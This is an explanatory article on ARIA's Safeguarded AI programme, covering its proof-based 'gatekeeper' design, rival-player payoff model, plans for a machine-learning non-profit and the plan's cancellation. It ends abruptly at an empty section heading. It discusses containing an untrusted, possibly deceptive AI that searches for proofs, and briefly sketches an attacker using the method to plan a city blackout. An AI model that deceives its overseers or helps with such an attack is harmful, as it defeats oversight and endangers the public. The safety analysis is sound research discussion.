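# Why ARIA proposed a new machine-learning organisation for its Safeguarded AI programme

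## What was the new organisation supposed to do?

Safeguarded AI is a £59m research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA launched it in 2024 to get useful work out of advanced AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. It planned to hand all of the programme's machine-learning work to one UK non-profit organisation and give it £18m, a little under a third of the budget. The organisation did not yet exist, so ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the first of two calls for proposals, asked applicants to design it, from the mission statement to the powers of the board.

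An Act of Parliament created ARIA, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it. Each ARIA programme has a director with wide freedom to choose what to fund. Safeguarded AI's was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad" who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, joined as scientific director in August 2024. He was to advise on the whole programme, particularly its machine learning and its applications, according to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024). Nora Ammann, the technical specialist, had helped to run the programme since before it began. She has since replaced Dalrymple as programme director, according to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*.

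### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple made the case for the programme in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), which ARIA calls the programme's thesis. It begins by criticising developers for relying largely on trying things out when they test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to the model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst answers they can. Both methods can uncover dangers but give little assurance that none remain, because the public will later use prompts, and long chains of prompts, that no tester thought of.

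Dalrymple wanted a stronger guarantee, that the probability of the system doing something unsafe would stay below a fixed figure for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) quotes him at the launch comparing this with the assurances people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Sampling alone cannot cover them all. A proof can cover every starting condition, but it applies only to mathematical objects, so proving anything about a power grid or a hospital requires a mathematical model of it.

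The first was a world model, which in this programme means an explicit mathematical description, which people can inspect, of the part of the world where an AI will act. For a power grid, it might describe the generators, lines and demand, and how each can change or fail. Teams of people have to audit the model because every later guarantee depends on its accuracy.

A safety specification then states, in the terms of the world model, which outcomes must be avoided and how unlikely they must be. In Dalrymple's example, an AI controller must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

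The last part is the proof certificate, which is evidence that a system meets its specification, written in a form that a small trusted program can check. Finding a proof about a complicated system may require a very capable AI that nobody has reason to trust, but people can still rely on the proof because the program that checks it is simple enough for them to verify.

The gatekeeper combines these pieces and lets an AI act only when there is adequate evidence that the action meets the agreed specification. Adapted copies of frontier models help human experts write the world model and the specification, and people review each change much as programmers review code. Training turns another copy into a controller for the particular job, with a structure that makes it easier to verify. A further copy searches for a certificate, and if the checker accepts it, the controller goes into service.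 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the second call for proposals, describes the result as a "secure production facility" in which the powerful general AI stays contained while narrower tools with guarantees come out.

Such a guarantee covers only what the world model includes. If the model of the grid leaves out some way a line can fail, a valid certificate offers no protection against that failure. Dalrymple therefore planned monitoring during use to catch data that did not fit the model. He also relaxed the standard of proof somewhat. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a revised text of the thesis, keeps strict upper bounds on risk as one option, but says the programme would also consider estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, as computation grows, provided that the method includes an adversarial search for bad cases.

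### Three technical areas, three objections

Dalrymple thought little research went into guarantees of this kind because most people considered them impossible or impractical. He divided the programme into technical areas, each meant to refute a sceptical claim.

Technical Area 1, "Scaffolding", was meant to address the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. Its teams would build a language and open-source tools that let experts who are not mathematicians write world models and specifications. Models from different fields had to fit together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model, for instance, would change demand in a power grid model. The proof checker was also part of this area.

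The new organisation was meant to take on Technical Area 2 (TA2), "Machine Learning". TA2 was a response to sceptics who accept that safety can be specified but argue that training an AI to provably meet the specification would not be economically competitive. Dalrymple wanted the TA2 team to produce a controller for some complex and important system, with safety bounds that others could verify. The controller would have to beat uncertified alternatives on both ordinary performance and resilience to bad events. A demonstration in simulation would be enough. Technical Area 3, "Applications", would handle real use. Its teams would aim to deploy a system in a field such as electricity, clinical trials or supply chains, to refute the claim that nobody would adopt such systems even if they worked because the economy would simply take up mainstream AI.

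(ARIA has since reused one of the labels. After a revision of the thesis in May 2026, its "TA2" covers applications in cybersecurity. Here TA2 always means the machine-learning work as ARIA planned it in 2024 and 2025.)

The case for competitive guarantees was partly commercial. ARIA pointed out at the launch that balancing Britain's power grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3. Even a small improvement would be worth a lot, but operators will not hand the grid to an AI they cannot rely on. But Dalrymple's larger ambition concerned the race to build powerful AI.

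### Why the guarantees had to be competitive

Suppose two rivals are each developing very powerful AI. The thesis calls them only "players", so they could be states or companies. Each can build mainstream AI with no special constraints, or commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period is over. The second course is safer, but it brings in less money for some years, and a player who follows it alone will probably lose the race.

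Dalrymple quantified this on a scale where 1 is the value of winning the race with mainstream AI that behaves as intended, and 0 is the value of an accident, whoever causes it. He assumed that mainstream AI leads to an accident 50% of the time and the safe design 0.6% of the time. A player who chooses the safe design against a mainstream rival has only a 5% chance of winning. If the rival wins and its mainstream AI behaves as intended, the loser gets 10% of the winner's value. Losing to a safe design is almost as good as winning, because its owner would share the benefits.

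The delay enters through a short formula. Let α₀ be the fraction of unconstrained AI's economic returns that the safe design earns during the constrained period, and let T be the length of that period in years. Afterwards returns are full. If γ is the yearly discount factor, the overall value of the safe path as a fraction of the mainstream one is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

Dalrymple based γ on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate at the time, 5.33%. If the constrained period lasts ten years and the safe design earns 16.9% of the full returns, α is about 0.66. These values give each player the following expected payoff:

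| A player's own choice | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 is what a player can expect from cheating, which means choosing mainstream AI while the other keeps to the safe design. The cheat wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, which leaves 0.475; the rest comes from the few races that the safe rival wins. Since 0.66 is more than 0.51, a player who expects the other to keep to the safe design does best to keep to it too. Both choosing safety is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing course alone. Both choosing mainstream AI is another, since 0.28 is more than 0.08. Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, and cooperating in it is rational only for players who trust each other to cooperate. This is one reason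 Dalrymple wanted the tools of Technical Area 1 to be open, so that rivals could use them to check the certificates of each other's systems.

In round numbers, the thesis says such an agreement requires a safe path that takes less than 15 years and keeps more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. A chart in the thesis marks three points, all of them assumptions, which Dalrymple described in the revised text. He supposed that people currently believe the safe path would take 30 years and keep 3% of the value. After a successful programme, they would believe it would take 13 years and keep 6%, while in reality it would take 10 years and keep 20% (the appendix gives 16.9% for the same point).

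With these figures, the formula shows what the programme was meant to change. At 30 years and 3%, mutual safety is worth about 0.23 to each player, less than the 0.28 from an unrestrained race, so neither would want the agreement. At 13 years and 6%, mutual safety is worth 0.53, only slightly more than the 0.50 from cheating, but enough for the agreement to hold.

The thesis leaves TA2's place in this argument implicit, but it is clear enough. If certified AI performs as well as uncertified AI in valuable jobs, α₀ rises, and if the machine learning can be made to work soon, T falls. In the model, the second effect is much stronger. With Dalrymple's other figures unchanged, cooperation would be rational for a delay of up to about 13 years even if the safe design earned nothing in the meantime. If it earned 5%, the limit would rise to about 14 years, and if it earned 20%, to between 18 and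 19.

The result also depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident. Dalrymple called that figure "minimally confident", the number for someone with no firm view either way, and did not present it as a forecast. He showed in the appendix that a low enough risk turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. At 10 years and 16.9%, the agreement fails once the players put the risk from mainstream AI below about 34%, and at 13 years and 6%, it fails below about 47%. On this model, a government or company that thought mainstream AI fairly safe would have no reason to join.

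So the game is reasonable evidence that faster and more competitive guarantees would help, but much weaker evidence that they would be enough. Dalrymple has since given up on the agreement, arguing in July 2026 that global coordination around the safe use of AI was no longer plausible, according to the episode description of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* (2026).

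### From the thesis to the second call

The first version of the thesis, which ARIA published in February 2024, already described TA2 as a major effort inside a single institution. The first funding call, worth £3.5m, was for Technical Area 1. In August 2024 the agency began looking for people who might found or join the TA2 organisation. ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) was open to individuals as well as to established AI laboratories and infrastructure companies, and scheduled a funding call for "later this year". An undated later version, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, moved the call to 2025 and gave the award as £18m.

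Phase 1 opened on 2 April 2025. ARIA offered a total of £1m, split among up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months on a full proposal. Each proposal had to cover the organisation's legal form, governance, security and long-term funding, as well as the research, which ARIA had by then divided into four technical objectives. ARIA worked in two stages to let more teams think their plans through and to lower the risk of the large award.

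Phase 2, the competition for the £18m, opened on 25 June 2025 with a deadline of 1 October. Teams without a Phase 1 grant could enter. Every applicant had to show conditional promises of at least £3.6m from other funders, so the winner would have started with £21.6m or more.

The work was to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, and ARIA had already fitted it into the schedule of the other technical areas. In May 2026 the organisation would approve the requirements for the Technical Area 1 software. In July the programme would narrow its applications to two to four, and in September the theorists would deliver the full specification of the modelling language. A year later the software teams would finish and hand their code to the new organisation to maintain. ARIA evidently expected the organisation to outlast the programme, since it asked applicants how they would fund it afterwards.

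All this depended on finding a good enough team. One of the thesis's open questions was whether ARIA could find strong enough people for TA2 in the UK or attract them there, and in the April call ARIA warned that it might fund nobody. It stopped the competition before choosing a winner, as its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reported that November.

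## Why did the work need frontier AI and a single team?

Engineers have long proved that particular controllers are safe, usually for systems small enough that a specialist could write the equations and find the proof. Dalrymple wanted guarantees for whole power grids and supply chains. He argued that at that scale, people needed very capable AI to help them write the world model and find the proof.

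Dalrymple's approach to world models drew on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton thought the world was too complex for researchers to build their understanding of it into AI systems, and that they should supply only general methods by which a system can discover that complexity for itself. Dalrymple followed this advice only in part. Mathematicians would design a general language for describing systems, and AI would help experts to describe a given grid in it. Letting a neural network learn the grid in its own internal terms might have followed Sutton more closely, but then nobody could have audited the model behind the guarantee.

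A proof can be easy to check even when it is hard to find, just as two large primes are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. Dalrymple could therefore leave the search for proofs to an untrusted AI, because if it made a mistake or tried to deceive its users, its proof would fail the check. He admitted that he did not know whether this would be feasible for the systems he had in mind.

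The checker gives no such protection against a false assumption that an AI slipped into the world model. That may be why, in the April 2025 call, Dalrymple gave AI systems of different strengths different jobs. Assistants of roughly human ability or less would help experts write the models and specifications. A far more advanced system, too dangerous to release, would search for controllers and certificates inside a secure container.

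### One model, several copies

The organisation was meant to start with a frontier model that a developer had already trained, rather than train its own from scratch. It would make copies ("forks") of the model and give each one different post-training, which is further training for a particular job. The original training would supply general knowledge of language, science and programming. Dalrymple set four objectives for the adapted copies.

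Objective (a) was world-modelling. Knowledge of a power grid, for example, is scattered across spreadsheets, engineering drawings, charts and scientific papers. The copies would turn this knowledge into a formal model, repair inconsistent data, and discuss each component with human experts. Dalrymple also hoped that the copies could propose models from measurements alone.

Objective (b), coherent reasoning, meant working out what follows from such a model. Exact calculation may take far too long, so Dalrymple suggested two shortcuts. The first, amortised inference, trains a neural network in advance on many probability questions about the model so that it can answer new ones quickly but approximately. The second uses a network to guide a conventional search algorithm by suggesting which possibilities to try first. The algorithm still does the logic, so a bad suggestion slows the search but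 doesn't make the answer wrong.

Objective (c), safety verification, was to establish whether a proposed action or plan meets the specification, ideally by producing a proof certificate. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Ammann and colleagues, 2024) also accepted a weaker result, an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm, especially when nobody can find a certificate or define the harm formally.

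Objective (d) was to train the policy, the rule by which a controller chooses its actions. A main policy would perform well in normal conditions, and a backup would perform less well but stay safe in a wider range of situations. The guarantees would cover a limited period ahead. During training, the verifier could block actions that failed its checks, so that the policy would learn only from permitted ones. The verifier could also supply examples of failure as extra training data.

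### An illustration: running a grid

In August 2024, Dalrymple listed balancing electricity supply and demand in real time as one possible application. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the parts would work together.

Suppose an AI is to run a regional grid, deciding every five minutes how much power to draw from each generator and battery. Experts and AI assistants write the world model. They agree on a specification that, from any permitted starting condition, the chance of the operator having to disconnect customers within 24 hours must be at most 1 in 100,000. Nobody could establish this by watching the grid, because a failure at that rate would occur about once in 274 years.

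The contained AI trains a controller and looks for a certificate. One suitable kind, a barrier certificate, gives every state of the grid a risk score that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever customers lose power. If the score starts at no more than 4 in a million, and its expected value rises by at most 0.02 in a million at each step under this controller, then the 288 five-minute steps in a day add at most 5.76 in a million. By a standard theorem, the chance of a disconnection during the day is then at most the total, 9.76 in a million, which is just under the permitted 10.

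The checker has to confirm that the conditions on the score hold in every state the world model allows, including states no one has simulated, but it does not have to follow every possible day.

Suppose the checker finds that the expected score rises too fast on a cold evening with one line out of service and the batteries nearly empty. The certificate fails, and the software returns that evening as a counterexample. The controller may be unsafe in those conditions, or the AI may have chosen a poor score for a safe controller. Either way, the counterexample goes into the training data and the AI tries again. Researchers call this cycle the learner-verifier framework, according to *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025). The controller stays out of service until a certificate passes.

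A fast version of the verifier keeps running alongside the controller. If it cannot confirm that the next action is safe, the system switches to the backup policy, which might keep more power stations in reserve at a higher cost. The switch has to happen early enough to help, so in an earlier call Dalrymple favoured certifying the backup for every state the main controller could reach within a short time.

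If no certificate turns up, the operator could fall back on an estimate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out a way of making one from several competing theories of how the world works. Each theory has a plausibility given the data so far, and each predicts some probability of harm from the proposed action. The method multiplies the two, picks the theory with the largest product, and takes that theory's prediction as the upper limit on the risk. For the grid, it might look like this:

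| Theory of line failures | Plausibility | Predicted chance of disconnection, per million | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines fail independently | 0.70 | 2 | 1.40 |
| Storms bring down neighbouring lines together | 0.28 | 8 | 2.24 |
| One failure overloads the other lines | 0.02 | 50 | 1.00 |

The second theory has the largest product, so the estimated limit is 8 in a million and the verifier accepts the action. But if the third theory is true, the real risk is 50 in a million, five times what the specification allows. Bengio and colleagues proved that such mistakes eventually stop as independent data accumulate, provided the true theory is among those considered. Their basic result does not give the amount of data needed. Records of ordinary line faults would help distinguish between the three theories, but the operator could not be sure when to start relying on the estimate.

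### How much of this needed a frontier model?

Some of the methods already exist without a new organisation. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes research at Oxford that trains neural networks on samples of a system's behaviour to serve as certificates, then uses a solver to check them against the full mathematical model. The method can also produce controllers that provably meet their specifications.

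Dalrymple's case for frontier AI therefore depends on scale and breadth. He wanted one way of working that would suit a grid, a clinical trial or a mobile phone network, without specialists having to start again each time. But according to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), AI controllers remain hard to explain and verify, and authorities would not dare to approve one that nobody can verify.

This is a good argument for access to a frontier model, but it does not show that the work needed a new organisation, because a company, a university or an existing institute could also post-train a copy. A new organisation would have started at a disadvantage, because it would have had no model of its own. It would have needed either a model with published parameters or an agreement with a developer. An affiliate of an AI company could have licensed its parent's model, an arrangement the calls explicitly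 allowed.

ARIA's June 2025 call did little to settle which model the applicants would copy or how they would get it. Dalrymple's fourteen questions to applicants, many of them in several parts, covered computing power, security, recruitment and relations with "leading for-profit AI labs", but none directly addressed either point.

### One team here, many elsewhere

ARIA deliberately spread its funding for the mathematical theory in Technical Area 1. Dalrymple expected to make 10 to 16 awards from the £3.5m available for the first year. Mathematical modelling had split into communities that did not know one another's concepts, which he saw as part of the problem to solve. He asked for work on important subproblems, not proposals that claimed to solve everything. Twice a year, the researchers would rate one another's collaboration in a confidential survey. A single lead author would later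 combine the results into one definition of the modelling language.

The machine-learning objectives were "interdependent, and should not be tackled in isolation nor in sequence", Dalrymple said in the April 2025 call. For the grid, for example, a certificate is of little use if the world model is wrong, and the reasoning tools of objective (b) help to find contradictions in that model. The verifier's counterexamples are used to improve the controller. The controller's design also determines how easy it is to verify, so a team that finished the controller before thinking about certificates might have to start again.

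Later research gives this argument some support. One existing method trains a controller together with a mathematical function that shows the controller will stay within a safe set of states. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* notes that the method is not intended for a finished controller supplied by someone else, because the training has to adjust the controller and the function together. Separate teams for objectives (c) and (d) could easily have run into this problem.

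The rest of the programme also needed a single partner for the machine-learning work. In the February 2025 call for the underlying software and user interfaces, Dalrymple planned to judge the software teams partly by whether they met the TA2 organisation's requirements for connecting their proof checker to its training. The organisation would later maintain the software teams' code. With four separate machine-learning teams, someone would have had to reconcile four sets of requirements and choose one team to take over the code.

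Still, ARIA's plans for the software weaken the case for a single team. ARIA expected to split the software and interface work among three to six teams sharing £14.2m, although those pieces also had to fit together closely. Dalrymple did not think any one applicant would have all the skills, and relied on shared requirements and roughly quarterly workshops to coordinate the teams. Similar arrangements might have worked for machine learning, especially as the software was going to return counterexamples in a common form.

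In a caption in the revised thesis, however, Dalrymple wrote that most of TA2's machine-learning tasks "can be decoupled", while the parts of Technical Area 1 would "overlap substantially". If so, ARIA divided overlapping work among many teams and gave a single team tasks that could mostly have been done separately. The caption may be left over from an earlier draft, because it still refers to "subareas" of TA2, which the same revision abolished. Even so, it suggests that Dalrymple once thought the tasks were easier to separate.

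The original plan divided TA2 into four formal subareas. Dalrymple explained that he removed them because he expected to fund the work as one award, so the decision to fund a single effort came before the new structure. One of the four, on how groups of people should decide about risks and releases, moved to Technical Area 1, where ARIA expected several academic groups to study it and publish openly. The split seems to have depended as much on whether the work would be open or secret as on whether it could be done separately. ARIA stated that the objectives depended on one another, but in the thesis and the two calls it left readers to infer that this was a reason for having one organisation.

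Even if the inference is right, a single team could sit inside an existing body, since Dalrymple said in the thesis that the institution could be "a unit or subsidiary of an existing organisation". Dalrymple's April 2025 call also allowed the institution to do work outside TA2. The focus ARIA wanted was for one group to coordinate the four objectives.

### What could £18m buy?

ARIA described the award as money to "kickstart" the research. With the £3.6m that the winner had to find elsewhere, the organisation would have had at least £10.8m a year for two years. If each employee cost £200,000 a year, including overheads, a staff of 25 would have cost £5m a year, leaving at least £5.8m for computing, security and everything else. Leading AI laboratories spend billions of pounds a year, more than 90 times that minimum budget.

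The comparison would rule out training a frontier model, but adapting one is much cheaper. The controllers could also be small. When Dalrymple listed what the modelling language should handle, his example of a large neural network had 100 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. The cost of searching for proofs is harder to estimate, because a difficult certificate could require almost any amount of computing. Public supercomputers might have helped, and ARIA asked applicants how they would work with the AI Research Resource, which gives British researchers access to such machines.

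A budget of this size was probably enough for a serious attempt at one demonstration in simulation, but it is more doubtful that it could have bought a lasting lead. Dalrymple asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed on each objective, then to forecast the effects of their own work and of general progress in AI, assuming that progress didn't slow. An adapted copy of a 2026 model might do worse than an ordinary model from 2027. The team could reuse its training data and methods on the newer model only if it got access again, and the extra benefit might shrink each time. ARIA reported that by November 2025 Dalrymple thought general progress had made a dedicated team much less valuable.

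## Why not fund an existing company or university?

In both 2025 calls, ARIA would not fund for-profit companies or "universities directly hosting TA2". Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford therefore could not apply directly, though either could have housed such a team. Dalrymple explained in a one-sentence footnote that he did not expect them to meet "our desiderata for robust organisational governance and security".

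This is the most direct reason ARIA's documents give for wanting a separate organisation, but it is only a prediction, and the footnote offers no evidence for it. The argument for it has to be drawn from the thesis and the questions applicants had to answer.

ARIA had no general objection to companies or universities. It wanted academics to work on the theory in Technical Area 1. In the thesis, Dalrymple invited entrepreneurs into Technical Area 3 and let them keep what they built as ordinary commercial property. The Technical Area 2 organisation didn't have to be new either, since the April 2025 call offered the funding to a "new or existing" non-profit.

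The footnote doesn't make clear which failing applied to companies and which to universities. Most likely, Dalrymple worried mainly about governance in companies and security in universities. When he listed the applicants he would welcome, he made first-class security a condition only for the academic ones. He also asked every applicant how they would stop "future profit incentives" from compromising the mission.

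### Affiliates and subsidiaries

Companies and universities could still take part by setting up an affiliate, which had to be a UK non-profit with its own board and legal structure. The affiliate could share its parent's brand and staff, accept money from its parent and license its parent's technology. Dalrymple suggested to AI companies that an affiliate would expand the market for their systems into critical infrastructure. Universities could create one alone or with partners. His examples were the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, and the Alan Turing Institute, which works on data science and AI.

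ARIA arrived at this arrangement in stages. In the thesis, Dalrymple was willing to accept a unit or subsidiary of an existing organisation, provided that a diverse board controlled what it released. ARIA first specified a non-profit in its August 2024 request. In a later, undated version, it dropped the word "non-profit" and weakened the board's "sole mission" of serving humanity to a "key mission". It restored both in the 2025 calls. ARIA did not explain the changes, but they suggest that it was more certain about the board than about the non-profit form.

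The difference between a subsidiary and an affiliate matters most when the organisation has something valuable to sell. A company usually owns its subsidiary and can replace the directors, so if they refused to release a profitable model, the company could appoint others who would. It could not do this with an affiliate that has a separate board, although it could still withdraw its money, staff and licences.

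Shared staff were a weak point in this plan. Dalrymple wanted to prevent leaks of "most concrete algorithmic ideas" as well as models. Someone who worked part of the week for the non-profit would still know about a successful training method when they returned to the parent company. A confidentiality agreement would help, but it is hard to enforce against someone who simply knows which of several approaches worked.

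### A recipe for any specification

Dalrymple wanted tight control because he thought the research would be dangerous if it succeeded. A general method for meeting specifications would work for harmful specifications too, because a proof cannot show that a specification is good.

In the thesis, Dalrymple warned that a specification might not account for everyone it affects. For example, a grid controller could keep the number of power cuts within the agreed limit while imposing nearly all of them on one poor district. He also expected success to "substantially facilitate AI misuse", even as it made accidents less likely.

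He did not give an example of misuse, but it is easy to construct one. Suppose an attacker has the same tools as the grid operator and a good model of the grid. The attacker specifies that a city must, with high probability, lose power for a week. The AI then searches for a sequence of actions that meets this specification, along with a proof that it will work in the model. Unreliable AI currently hinders both attackers and operators, and the method would remove that obstacle.

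The programme's own guarantees would not have prevented such misuse. Dalrymple asked the TA2 team to concentrate on harm the AI system itself might cause, which leaves out harm its user intends. Protection against misuse therefore depended on controlling who had the technology.

An organisation that offers a model over the internet can cut off a customer who abuses it, but it cannot take back a paper explaining the method or the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) once they are published. Dalrymple wanted nothing to spread irreversibly, at least at first, so the organisation would review every publication, commercial licence and release of weights, including releases to other teams in the programme.

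### Closed research and open tools

The thesis called for secure premises, strict confidentiality agreements and rules about staff devices. The organisation could take out patents, which have to disclose how an invention works, but Dalrymple expected it to keep most of its inventions as trade secrets. By June 2025 he was letting applicants decide how to handle intellectual property. He still required a secure environment, and referred them to a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research institute.

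Technical Area 1, by contrast, required its teams to publish their papers openly and release their software under open-source licences. Dalrymple hoped this would speed up adoption, and he thought a patchwork of private rights would make it harder for rivals to check one another's certificates. Presumably he also thought it much safer to publish a program that checks proofs than an AI that finds them.

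The difference helps to explain why a university seemed a poor host for TA2. Academics build their careers on publications, doctoral students have to write theses that others can read, and visitors come and go. ARIA did not spell out these reasons. But universities can keep secrets when they organise themselves to do so. Lincoln Laboratory, which does classified research for the US military, has been part of MIT since 1951. Security is therefore a good argument for separate premises and rules, but a weaker one for a separate legal body.

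A new organisation would also have had no security record, so ARIA could have judged only its plans and the people behind them. Starting fresh would have let it build everything around secrecy, with no open networks or habits to change. But it would have had to pay for "world-class cybersecurity" from a budget that also covered research and computing, while a leading AI company already has a security department and much more money.

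Dalrymple has since described the companies' security more favourably. In his 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that the leading laboratories were already moving up RAND's scale of security levels because competition with one another and the threat of spies gave them enough reason to. He thought the highest level was still beyond current technology but expected it within a few years. If he was right, security was not a strong reason to exclude the leading AI companies. But good security does not stop a company's own managers from selling something dangerous, so the main argument against funding a company is about governance.

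Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the research. This is less serious for the guarantees themselves, because outsiders could still check the certificates.

Outsiders would have found the board much harder to scrutinise, since they would not have known what it was considering for release. To address this, Dalrymple wanted social scientists from Technical Area 1 to look for ways the organisation's procedures for release decisions might fail. That is a useful check, but the call gave these researchers no power to block a release. He also wanted the organisation to share safety information with foreign partners, who might have noticed problems, but only where the board judged that this served the mission.

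### Keeping the mission

Second-phase applicants could write up to 40 pages about the organisation but no more than 10 about the technical plan. Dalrymple admitted that ARIA did not know what the best structure would be. He reserved the right to share the general ideas in one team's governance answers with its competitors so that all could improve.

Many of his questions were about what happens when a non-profit owns something valuable. He asked which legal form would keep future profits from distorting the mission, suggesting options such as a charitable foundation or a community interest company. He also asked how applicants would make features such as non-profit status "as far as possible, immutable".

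The law would have partly protected the organisation's inventions. A British charity must use its assets for its charitable purposes, and a community interest company has a similar restriction, known as an asset lock. But neither rule would stop the organisation from selling an invention at a fair price or granting one company exclusive rights to it. Dalrymple therefore asked separately how applicants would avoid losing the inventions through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence.

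Dalrymple also asked what would make the board do its job, and how its members would be chosen and replaced. A board with the right stated mission can still give way under pressure. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm four years later to raise money. When the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, staff and investors objected, and Altman returned within a week. Dalrymple's questions cover much of what went wrong at OpenAI, though he did not mention the company.

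Dalrymple did not directly criticise any existing laboratory in them, but he implied that a company that has to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors will sooner or later let this affect what it releases. Some TA2 results would have been especially tempting to use in commercial products. A method for making AI reason more consistently about a power grid might also improve an ordinary chatbot, and a company that owned both would have a strong reason to use it there. The safety research would then have helped speed up the race, which Dalrymple hoped to slow.

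A non-profit might also have found it easier to work with rival companies and governments. Dalrymple asked applicants how they would share safety-critical information and avoid "undue incentives to race ahead at the expense of safety". An organisation with no competing product has less to lose by sharing its findings than a company, which gives up an advantage over its competitors. That would have suited the agreement between rivals that Dalrymple had in mind.

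The organisation's board would serve humanity at large, but applicants also had to explain how the organisation would remain an asset to the UK. These aims would usually be compatible, but if a foreign hospital system wanted a licence that British officials opposed, the board would have had to choose between the two aims, and the calls included no guidance on which came first.

### Whose money?

ARIA required applicants to find £3.6m elsewhere, which could have brought back some of the pressures it was trying to avoid. A donor might expect a seat on the board, and a company might want early access to the results. The money was partly for running costs outside the research, and partly to help the organisation become independent of ARIA, as Dalrymple wanted.

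The £3.6m was a sixth of the minimum starting budget, so it would probably not have given any outside funder control. The organisation would have faced greater pressure after 2027, when it would have had to replace ARIA's entire grant. Selling licences would have been an obvious way to do this, but it would have given the non-profit much the same reason as a company to release things too soon. Dalrymple asked applicants what model for economic returns they would adopt, if any, and how it would fit with their non-profit status, but he did not rule out commercial income.

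Bengio faced the same choices when he founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025, ten months after joining Safeguarded AI. LawZero develops AI meant to be safe by design, and is a non-profit so that it can be "insulated from market and government pressures". According to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*, he told the Financial Times that he doubted commercial laboratories such as OpenAI would stay true to their original missions.

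He put it more gently in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit. The leading companies had the resources to try a different approach to AI, he said, but they were so preoccupied with short-term survival that they had little attention to spare for it. He blamed fierce competition rather than bad will. This adds to ARIA's argument, since a company might neglect the research even if it could be trusted with the results. Bengio was explaining his own project, not ARIA's decision, but he was also advising Dalrymple on TA2, and his concerns about profit closely match the questions to applicants.

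LawZero also shows that a non-profit could raise about as much from donors as the TA2 organisation's minimum budget. It started with $30 million (roughly £22m at the time) for a team of more than 15 researchers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Its backers included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Few applicants, however, could have matched Bengio's reputation. By 2026 he was negotiating with several governments and expected to raise hundreds of millions of dollars, which may make it harder for LawZero to stay insulated from government pressure.

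Even a well-funded non-profit would have depended on the companies for models. LawZero's plans include training small models from scratch and adapting larger ones trained by other developers. The TA2 organisation could have used a model with published weights, which nobody can withdraw, but such a model might have been weaker than the best available. If it had licensed a model instead, the developer could have set conditions, raised the price or refused to supply the next version, even without a seat on the organisation's board.

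Dalrymple recognised at least part of this problem, because he asked how applicants would get enough computing power and money "without compromising the integrity of your governance structures". But an affiliate that relied on its parent for its model, its staff and much of its money would have struggled to defy the parent for long, whatever the terms of its constitution.

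## Why did ARIA cancel the plan?

ARIA stopped the competition because Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon do much of what the new organisation planned to train its copies to do. He decided this shortly before applications closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA announced the decision on 28 November.

By the summer ARIA had paid "a handful of teams" to write full proposals, as Dalrymple put it in the June call. Teams that had missed the April deadline had until 17 August to send in a shorter plan. If it was good enough, they could discuss it with Dalrymple's staff and Bengio, but they got no money.

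ARIA's archive of past calls doesn't name the funded teams. The best clues are in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025), which lists contracts and payments above £25,000. In July 2025 ARIA signed two three-month awards for Safeguarded AI, £99,975 to the Manufacturing Technology Centre and £106,750 to a company called Recursive Safeguarding. Three months is about right for Phase 1, but the entries give no technical area, and the manufacturing centre could equally have been working on applications. In September ARIA also paid £25,594 to Conjecture, a London AI company, for an unspecified research project.

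Dalrymple explained the cancellation in an interview that ARIA published in November. He had mentioned to Ammann and to ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, that he would more likely than not choose nobody. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that he could abandon the process so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive, Ilan Gur.

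ARIA gave no date for this conversation, but Dalrymple's account suggests it took place in September. He did not plan to review the proposals until late October, so he was probably not reacting to finished applications. He may still have had doubts about the teams he had met, and he had warned in April that ARIA might fund nobody. But he said in November that the reason was that any dedicated team had become less valuable, which would have counted against a strong applicant too. By then, serious applicants had probably written most of their 30 to 50 pages and sought promises of £3.6m from other funders.

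### What METR measured

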